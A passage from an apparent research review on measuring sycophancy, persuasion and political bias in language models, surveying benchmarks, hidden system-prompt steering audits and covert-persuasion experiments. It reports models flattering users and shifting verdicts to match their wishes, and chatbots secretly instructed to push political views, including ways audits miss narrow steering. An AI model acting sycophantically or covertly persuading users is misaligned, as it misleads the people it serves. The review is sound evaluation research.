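Bhalla and Gligorić measure sycophancy with SWAY, the logarithm of the ratio between a model's agreement under a favorable nudge and its agreement under an opposed one. SWAY requires no human comparisons, and it needs no judge because the model's answer is limited to one token. The results therefore concern verdicts, and the researchers didn't test whether the same nudges would change a full reply.

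Six models answered 500 prompts from each of three sources. On "Am I the Asshole?" posts, the average score ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. A score of 0.52 means a verdict was about 3.3 times as common when the user nudged the model toward it as when the user nudged the model away from it. On disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.66. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06, so its answers leaned slightly away from the user's view.

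The highest scores came when models chose the better of two answers to a question. Mistral averaged 1.35 and reached 5.97 when the nudge was a confident command. The 5.97 is so high because the published formula uses a small constant, one millionth, to prevent division by zero. It corresponds to Mistral choosing the first answer about 93% of the time when nudged toward it and never when nudged away. If Mistral had chosen the first answer just once in 500 tries when nudged away, the score would have been 2.67. The influence is very large either way, but averages that include such scores are hard to interpret. Models may also treat a command as an instruction to follow rather than an opinion to defer to.

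Scores generally rose with the certainty the user expressed. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some of them and made others worse. It worked better to show them examples of considering what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. On the disputed questions, this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score for the most confident nudges from 1.40 to 0.02.

### How the user asks

Small differences in grammar can change how much a model agrees with the user. According to a summary by Bhalla and Gligorić, Dubois and colleagues (2026) found in controlled experiments that models were substantially more sycophantic when the user made a statement than when they asked a question, and that first-person wording increased the effect further. A user who writes "I think I should open the bakery" might therefore get a more favorable reply than one who writes "Should I open the bakery?"

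Parikh tested 106 models on a form in between, the tag question. The prompts concerned 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat or whether to rent or buy a home. Each prompt about one option was paired with a matching prompt about the other, so a model's preference for either option cancels out. Models could answer only yes or no. The table shows how often they said yes, averaged over all models.

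| Neutral question | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1, 1.4 or 17.0 points, depending on the neutral question used for comparison. A sycophantic model should agree more, because "right?" shows which answer the user wants. With the neutral question that gave the 17.0-point drop, 81 models agreed significantly less and none significantly more. With the one that named both options, 14 agreed significantly less and 12 significantly more. The same models therefore look resistant to pressure or roughly indifferent to it, depending on the neutral question.

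The wording of a neutral question can change the model's answer, which is a serious problem for tests that use that answer as the reference point. "Should I go with Luna?" invites a yes because either name would do, while a question that names both options often gets a no for each. Evaluators of free-text advice should expect a similar effect. "Is the bakery a good idea?" and "Should I leave my job for the bakery?" could both seem neutral, but the measured effect of mentioning a gut feeling may depend on which one the evaluator picks.

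Comparing two cues in the same sentence requires no neutral question. In all three wordings, "maybe?" drew at least 20 percentage points more agreement than "right?". This may be partly because either name could "maybe" be the better one. At 68% agreement averaged over both options, the models must have said yes to both names at least 36% of the time.

Parikh's results seem to conflict with SWAY, where more certainty produced more agreement. The phrasing may explain the difference. When Parikh's user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and in 105 of the 106 models. That user is at least as committed as one who writes "right?", so the newer models that resist tag questions aren't resisting confidence in general. An evaluator who tested them only with tag questions could wrongly conclude that they aren't sycophantic.

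Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found a different pattern on factual questions. They tested 14 models on about 42,000 questions with short, known answers. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy most, from 57% to 28%, when the user presented it as a view shared with the model, by writing "We think the answer is" and asking what "we" think. Claiming expertise made a difference of at most two points. Seo and colleagues suggest that authority matters more on questions open to dispute, so their ranking of cues may not apply to advice.

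### Cues in free-text advice

*SyPS* tests some of the same cues on free-text advice. Nine open-weight models answered all eight versions of the 3,027 requests from *ELEPHANT*. On a sample of 500 replies, the GPT-4 judge's yes-or-no labels matched human labels 86.4% of the time (kappa = 0.73). In the study's other two datasets, answers end in a verdict or a choice between agreeing and disagreeing.

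Across the three datasets, models often became more sycophantic when the prompt asked for reassurance or expressed distress, and tended to become less so when it invited the opposite view or told them to judge independently. But on the free-text advice, sycophancy was already high with the neutral prompt and stayed high in most variants. A cue can't raise a rate that is already near 100%, so the yes-or-no label may explain this result more than a lack of influence does. A judge that rated how strong each endorsement was could still detect a change.

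*SyPS* also reports a sensitivity score, which is the share of variant pairs that get different labels. If four of a request's eight replies are sycophantic, 16 of the 28 pairs differ and the score is 0.57. The score doesn't show whether a cue makes replies more or less sycophantic, and it includes sampling noise. A model that ignored every cue and endorsed the user at random half the time would average 0.50. The changes relative to the neutral prompt are better evidence because random changes tend to cancel out over thousands of requests.

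### When a model agrees with both stances

Buchan had Llama-3-8B answer yes or no and then explain its answer. This format falls between a forced choice and free text, but the results use only the yes or no. The test covered 25 topics with two opposing statements each. On seven topics, including tea or coffee and summer or winter, the model agreed more than 60% of the time with both statements. The prompt told the model to act as a friend having a casual conversation, so some of this agreement may be ordinary politeness.

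Testing both stances also shows when a remedy for sycophancy goes too far. Buchan adjusted the model's internal activations to make it agree less, and its agreement with opinions on matters of taste collapsed, as intended. But its agreement with correct statements, such as "the Earth is round", also fell by about 20%. A test that used only opinions and false statements would have missed this drop.

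### Which designs support a claim of sycophancy

The studies that isolate the cue best mostly restrict the reply, and most of those that allow free text have weaker controls.

| Study | Compared with | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, *ELEPHANT* features | People | Free text |
| Cheng and colleagues, *ELEPHANT* verdicts | The other person's account | Forced verdict |
| Cheng and colleagues, *Science* | People | Free text |
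| Pulipaka and colleagues | Written rules | Free-text conversation |
| Bhalla and Gligorić | Opposed nudge | One token |
| Parikh | Neutral question and other cues | Yes or no |
| *SyPS*, advice | Neutral prompt | Free text |
| Buchan | Opposite stance | Yes or no, then free text |

Comparing a model's answers with people's can support the claim that the model approves of its users more than those people do. That may be worth knowing even if no cue is involved, because the model's encouragement can lead a user into a bad decision even if it encourages everyone equally. To claim that the model adapts its advice to please the user, the evaluator has to vary what the user wants and hold the facts constant. The most direct way is to use opposed cues. Presenting a conflict from each side also works if both versions contain the same facts. By adding a neutral prompt, the evaluator can also measure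 how far the advice shifts from what the model ordinarily gives, provided that they try several neutral wordings.

Pradhan and colleagues made one of these comparisons with full advice, so one-word answers aren't required. In the bakery example, an evaluator could send two prompts with the same facts about rent and savings, one adding "my gut says yes" and the other "my gut says no". A judge that can't see the cue would then score the recommendation, the seriousness of the warnings and the warmth separately. The evaluator would use a sample of human labels to correct the judge's errors. If only the warmth changed, the model would have responded to the user's mood and given the same advice. If the warning about savings disappeared for the hopeful user, the evaluator would have good grounds for calling the reply sycophantic, because the user's hope doesn't affect how long the savings will last.

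## Measuring persuasion and political steering in free text

Sycophancy tests vary what the user wants to hear. Persuasion research makes similar comparisons, but the word "persuasion" covers three effects that are easy to confuse. A user's message can change the opinion a model expresses. A hidden instruction or a stray paragraph in the prompt can bias the answers that users receive. Text written by an AI can change what people think and later write. An evaluator can measure changes in a model's answers without human participants, but has to ask people to find out whether they changed their minds.

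### Does a message change the model's opinion?

Suppose a model writes short essays on whether a city should adopt rent control, and a blinded judge rates their support for the policy at 50 out of 100 on average. When the prompt also includes 120 words from a user who favors rent control, the average rises to 66. The message gives reasons, but it also sounds certain, mentions the user's economics degree and repeats its main point. Any of these could have caused the rise, and so could adding 120 words of any kind.

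To separate these effects, the evaluator can write several messages of equal length. The figures here are invented.

| 120-word message | Average support |
|---|---|
| Off-topic paragraph about autumn | 52 |
| Position stated once, then neutral filler | 54 |
| Position stated six times in different words | 57 |
| Position stated once, with claims of certainty | 58 |
| Position stated once, with claims of expertise | 56 |
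| Position stated once, with reasons | 62 |

Unrelated text adds 2 points, and stating the position adds another 2. Repetition adds 3 points, certainty 4, expertise 2 and reasons 8, each compared with the message that uses neutral filler. If these effects simply added up, support would reach 71, but the original message only brought it to 66, so some of the effects must overlap. The evaluator would need to combine them in a crossed design to find out which.

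The model may also repeat the user's reasons in its essay without accepting them, so the judge should rate the essay's conclusion separately. Researchers can test the effect of the reasons by replacing them with equally long facts about housing that don't support rent control. If support for rent control rises just as much, the model is probably responding to the appearance of an argument.

Changing position for a good reason isn't a fault, and the *FIGS* rules for free-text conversations allow for it. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, some simulated users succeeded more often than others. The difference could come from better reasons or more insistence, and matched messages would help show which.

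A model's "opinion" here is only the position its replies tend to take while the message is in the prompt. Unlike a persuaded person, a model ordinarily doesn't carry the new view into the next conversation unless the software stores the message and supplies it again.

### Irrelevant paragraphs and political answers

The off-topic message is an important control because unrelated text can shift a model's political answers. D'Avenia and Basile (2025) tested this in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs* with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "All authority should be questioned." The test gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and 10.

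D'Avenia and Basile inserted the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article about a household object, a musical genre or a US president before the question. The model then wrote a free-text opinion on each statement, and a judge converted the text into one of the test's four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They repeated this with ten wordings of the question and four *jailbreaks*, here meaning added instructions that push the model to commit to one view. This produced 2,480 replies and 40 pairs of scores for each paragraph. The judge agreed with one researcher's hand labels on 91% of a set of 200 replies.

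The table shows some of the average shifts relative to the prompt with no paragraph. Positive numbers are shifts to the right or toward more authoritarian views, and asterisks mark shifts that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Paragraph | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.19* | 0.33 |
| Sink | 0.68 | 0.97* |
| Classical music | 1.01* | 0.79* |
| Gospel music | 0.58 | 1.46* |
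| Jazz | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| Donald Trump | 5.25* | 3.01* |
| Barack Obama | −1.58* | −0.57* |

The paragraph about a table moved the model about 1 point on the economic scale, which is about how far apart the test's website placed Trump and Biden in 2020.

It's less clear that the table itself caused the shift. The six objects all moved the model, on average 0.90 points to the right and 0.46 points toward authoritarian answers. Perhaps any encyclopedia paragraph would do the same. If the evaluator uses the average object as the baseline instead of no paragraph, classical music has almost no effect on the model's economic position, and jazz, which seemed neutral, moves it about 0.8 points to the left. As in the study of Reddit opinions by Zheng and colleagues, the choice of neutral prompt changes which cues appear to matter.

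In some replies, the model seemed to take on a role. One began, "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends)", and others imitated the president in the paragraph. But many replies to the object paragraphs didn't mention the object, so reading them wouldn't reliably reveal the influence.

These results come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose refusal mechanism had been disabled because the original took no clear stance in about 35% of its replies. When the original took a stance, the altered model gave the same answer, out of four possible answers, only 68% of the time. D'Avenia and Basile also tested Mistral models, in which objects generally had little effect. The study used only one paragraph per object, and a different description of a table might produce a different shift. The study is good evidence that irrelevant text can shift free-text political answers, but it doesn't show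 how much it would shift those of a current commercial model.

### Auditing a chatbot for hidden instructions

A company can also deliberately slant answers through the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Users noticed, but they could easily miss a subtler change.

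*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) proposes monitoring a chatbot from outside. An auditor asks it general questions about politics or religion, saves the replies, and asks the same questions again later. The auditor then embeds both batches of replies, measures the cosine similarity between their average embeddings, and runs a permutation test that shuffles replies within each question. The method adapts Prompt Detective, a test for whether two services use the same system prompt.

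To simulate steering, Kröger and Barkett added sentences to a neutral system prompt. Some told the model that it held a religious belief. Others told it that it believed a conspiracy theory and should let that belief guide its replies without mentioning it. None of the questions were about the theory. The first two rows of the table add up the results for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

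| Change to the system prompt | Changes detected | False alarms when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Conspiracy theory | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Christian conservative version of Grok 4's prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The detection rates are impressive, although all 37 detections for Grok 4 come from a single modified prompt. The false alarm rates only measure how often the test raises an alarm when the system prompt is unchanged, but companies revise these prompts for many harmless reasons. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger the test. An auditor therefore can't conclude from an alarm alone that the politics of the answers changed. The auditor would need harmless edits to a system prompt as a baseline, like the paraphrases of Yang and colleagues.

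The audit also can't detect a tilt that was there from the start, because it compares the chatbot only with its own earlier answers. Frequent monitoring makes false alarms likely. An auditor who tests once a week at the 5% level, without correcting for repeated tests, has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The audit could miss a narrow instruction if its questions don't touch the instruction's topic. Velez and colleagues gave a chatbot a hidden instruction to argue for or against universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. At that rate, 20 conversations picked at random have a 50% chance of containing no mention of it. Before the experiment, the researchers replayed users' earlier conversations with the instruction added and counted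 how often the chatbot brought up basic income. This is a good way to estimate how many real conversations an instruction would affect, but it requires access to those conversations and control of the system prompt, which outside auditors rarely have.

### Slanted political prompts

An evaluator can test for political tilt specifically by varying the politics of the request. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for the Democratic position on healthcare and one for the Republican position. A one-sided reply can be appropriate because the user often asks for one side. The quality of the help should stay the same, so the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two replies have similar depth, engagement and strength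 of evidence.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts and the other models ran with theirs, which could explain some of the differences. A low score doesn't show which side a model favors. Llama might consistently write better essays for one party, or it might write uneven pairs that favor each party equally often. Subtracting the number of pairs that favor one side from the number that favor the other, as OpenAI's researchers did for stereotypes, would distinguish these cases.

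The standard is also open to dispute. If research strongly supports one side of an empirical question, a model that presents equally strong evidence for both sides misrepresents the research.

As judges, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs of replies, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar evaluation. Chance could explain much of this agreement. If each judge approved 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them, and 92% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.56. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the judges differed most on Llama 4, the lowest-scoring model. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply only said that the issue was complex, while Sonnet 4.5 counted this as uneven treatment.

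OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, instead of paired requests. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. The GPT-5 thinking model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for faults such as amplifying the user's stance, covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero. The worst average scores among the models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

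Charged liberal questions raised the scores more than charged conservative ones, but the questions differ in more than their politics, so this doesn't establish that the models favor liberals. On the US border, the liberal question alleges racism and mentions children dying, while the conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use the military. The models could be reacting to the emotional content or to the requests. Adding "I vote Democrat" or "I vote Republican" to one neutral question would isolate the user's politics much better, but wouldn't test how models respond to provocation.

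OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Since most conversations aren't political, this figure could be tiny even if bias were common in political conversations.

People can also judge the answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two coauthors asked users to assess popular models, and that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant. These ratings directly measure whether an answer seems fair to its readers. However, what seems neutral depends on the reader's own politics, so perceived slant can't replace a comparison of the answers.

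### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 participants wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their text. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed one group's assistant to argue that social media is good and the other's to argue that it is bad.

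A separate panel of 500 people labelled each sentence as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. The researchers scored each sentence 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores in each post. Each assistant moved the average about 0.29, or half a standard deviation, toward its side compared with posts by people who wrote alone.

But the assistant wrote some of the text in those posts. Participants accepted 11.5% of their sentences whole and wrote another 25% jointly with it. Among the suggestions the panel labelled, 86% of whole sentences and 62% of completions supported the assigned side. If the accepted text had the same mix and replaced sentences like those of the group without an assistant, it alone would move the average by roughly 0.20 to 0.25, depending on whether the remaining suggestions were neutral or opposed. The participants' own sentences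 may therefore have changed very little.

Scoring only the sentences people typed themselves doesn't fully solve this. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence about friendship may use their remaining sentences for the drawbacks, so the assistant affects which sentences the evaluator keeps. This is another filter of the kind Pan and Pan analyze.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 1,291 of these writing sessions and separated the text people typed from the suggestions they accepted. People typed more about a topic when the assistant had suggested it more often. The suggestions may have given them ideas, and interviews with 19 other writers support this. One had planned to stress the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". However, the assistant also continued whatever the writer had begun, so a writer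 who started on mental health would tend to get suggestions about mental health. It's therefore impossible to tell from the association alone how much the suggestions changed what people typed.

An essay can misrepresent its writer's opinion even if the writer has approved it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked people in the UK to write a paragraph on a political proposition, then to edit an AI-written version until it reflected their view. The writers changed only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know AI was involved rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they read the AI version. Both paragraphs were supposed to express the same person's opinion, so a similar shift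 in AI-assisted essays wouldn't show that the writers had changed their minds.

Asking people about their attitudes later avoids the problem because their answers contain no AI text. After the writing task, though not immediately, Jakesch and colleagues asked all participants whether social media is good for society. Of those who had used the favorable assistant, 45% said yes, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two assistants shifted attitudes by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, less than half the effect on the posts. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that using the assistant affected their stated attitudes, at least briefly.

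The attitude question came in the same session, so some participants may have answered to stay consistent with what they had just posted. To learn whether the effect lasts, researchers could bring people back a week later and ask it again. They could also have them write a new essay without the assistant, to measure directly whether the AI had changed what they write.

### From a model's answers to people's beliefs

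Evaluators can't convert a shift in a model's answers into a shift in readers' beliefs. A reader may never ask about the topic, may skim past the slanted sentence, or may read it and disagree. Velez and colleagues measured how much this matters in an eight-week experiment with 3,160 registered voters, who used a chatbot the researchers had built. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on basic income. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single openly persuasive conversation, and everyone else had a chat about autumn instead.

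Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The smaller effect is barely distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069).

Lack of exposure explains part of the gap, since 40% of the people with the instructed chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The instruction raised the share of people who encountered the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction worked only through those conversations, its effect on the people it reached was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.51), which is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden persuasion was also weaker, with a median of 54 words about basic income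 per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Hidden instructions can have larger effects when people do discuss the topic. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favorably or to be balanced. The favorable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

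A study that links slanted answers to beliefs has to assign the slant at random. Comparing people who happened to get more slanted replies with people who got fewer isn't enough, because the replies depend on what people ask, and people who ask about politics differ from those who don't. The study also has to save the replies each person receives, so that a blinded judge can measure how slanted they were.

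Röttger and colleagues' results show how this kind of comparison can mislead. They had 7,996 readers rate their agreement with propositions before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.87 points when the AI version had changed readers' impressions of the writer a lot, and not significant when it had changed them little. They conclude that this distortion drives the persuasion. But they also found that AI distorted weak writing more than strong writing, so the AI versions may have had a larger advantage in the high-distortion pairs because the human paragraphs were worse.

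The study also needs a control conversation. *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots affect views on policy, included one partly because six of its twelve topics were about chatbots. Talking to a chatbot about any subject could change someone's opinion on those six.

Finally, researchers should measure attitudes on the same scale before and after, as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) did with three questions per issue. Analyzing the earlier answers too makes small effects much easier to detect. With groups the size of those in the hidden-persuasion comparison, the final answers alone would give a standard error of about 0.040 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect. The study's actual standard error was 0.018, presumably because the analysis also used the earlier answers.

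Asking people whether the AI influenced them cannot replace these measurements, because they may not notice the influence. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), a small study of 24 students, compared a chatbot that agreed with users' mistaken ideas about a programming task with one that corrected them. The students kept more of their misconceptions with the agreeable chatbot, but 71% noticed no difference between the two.
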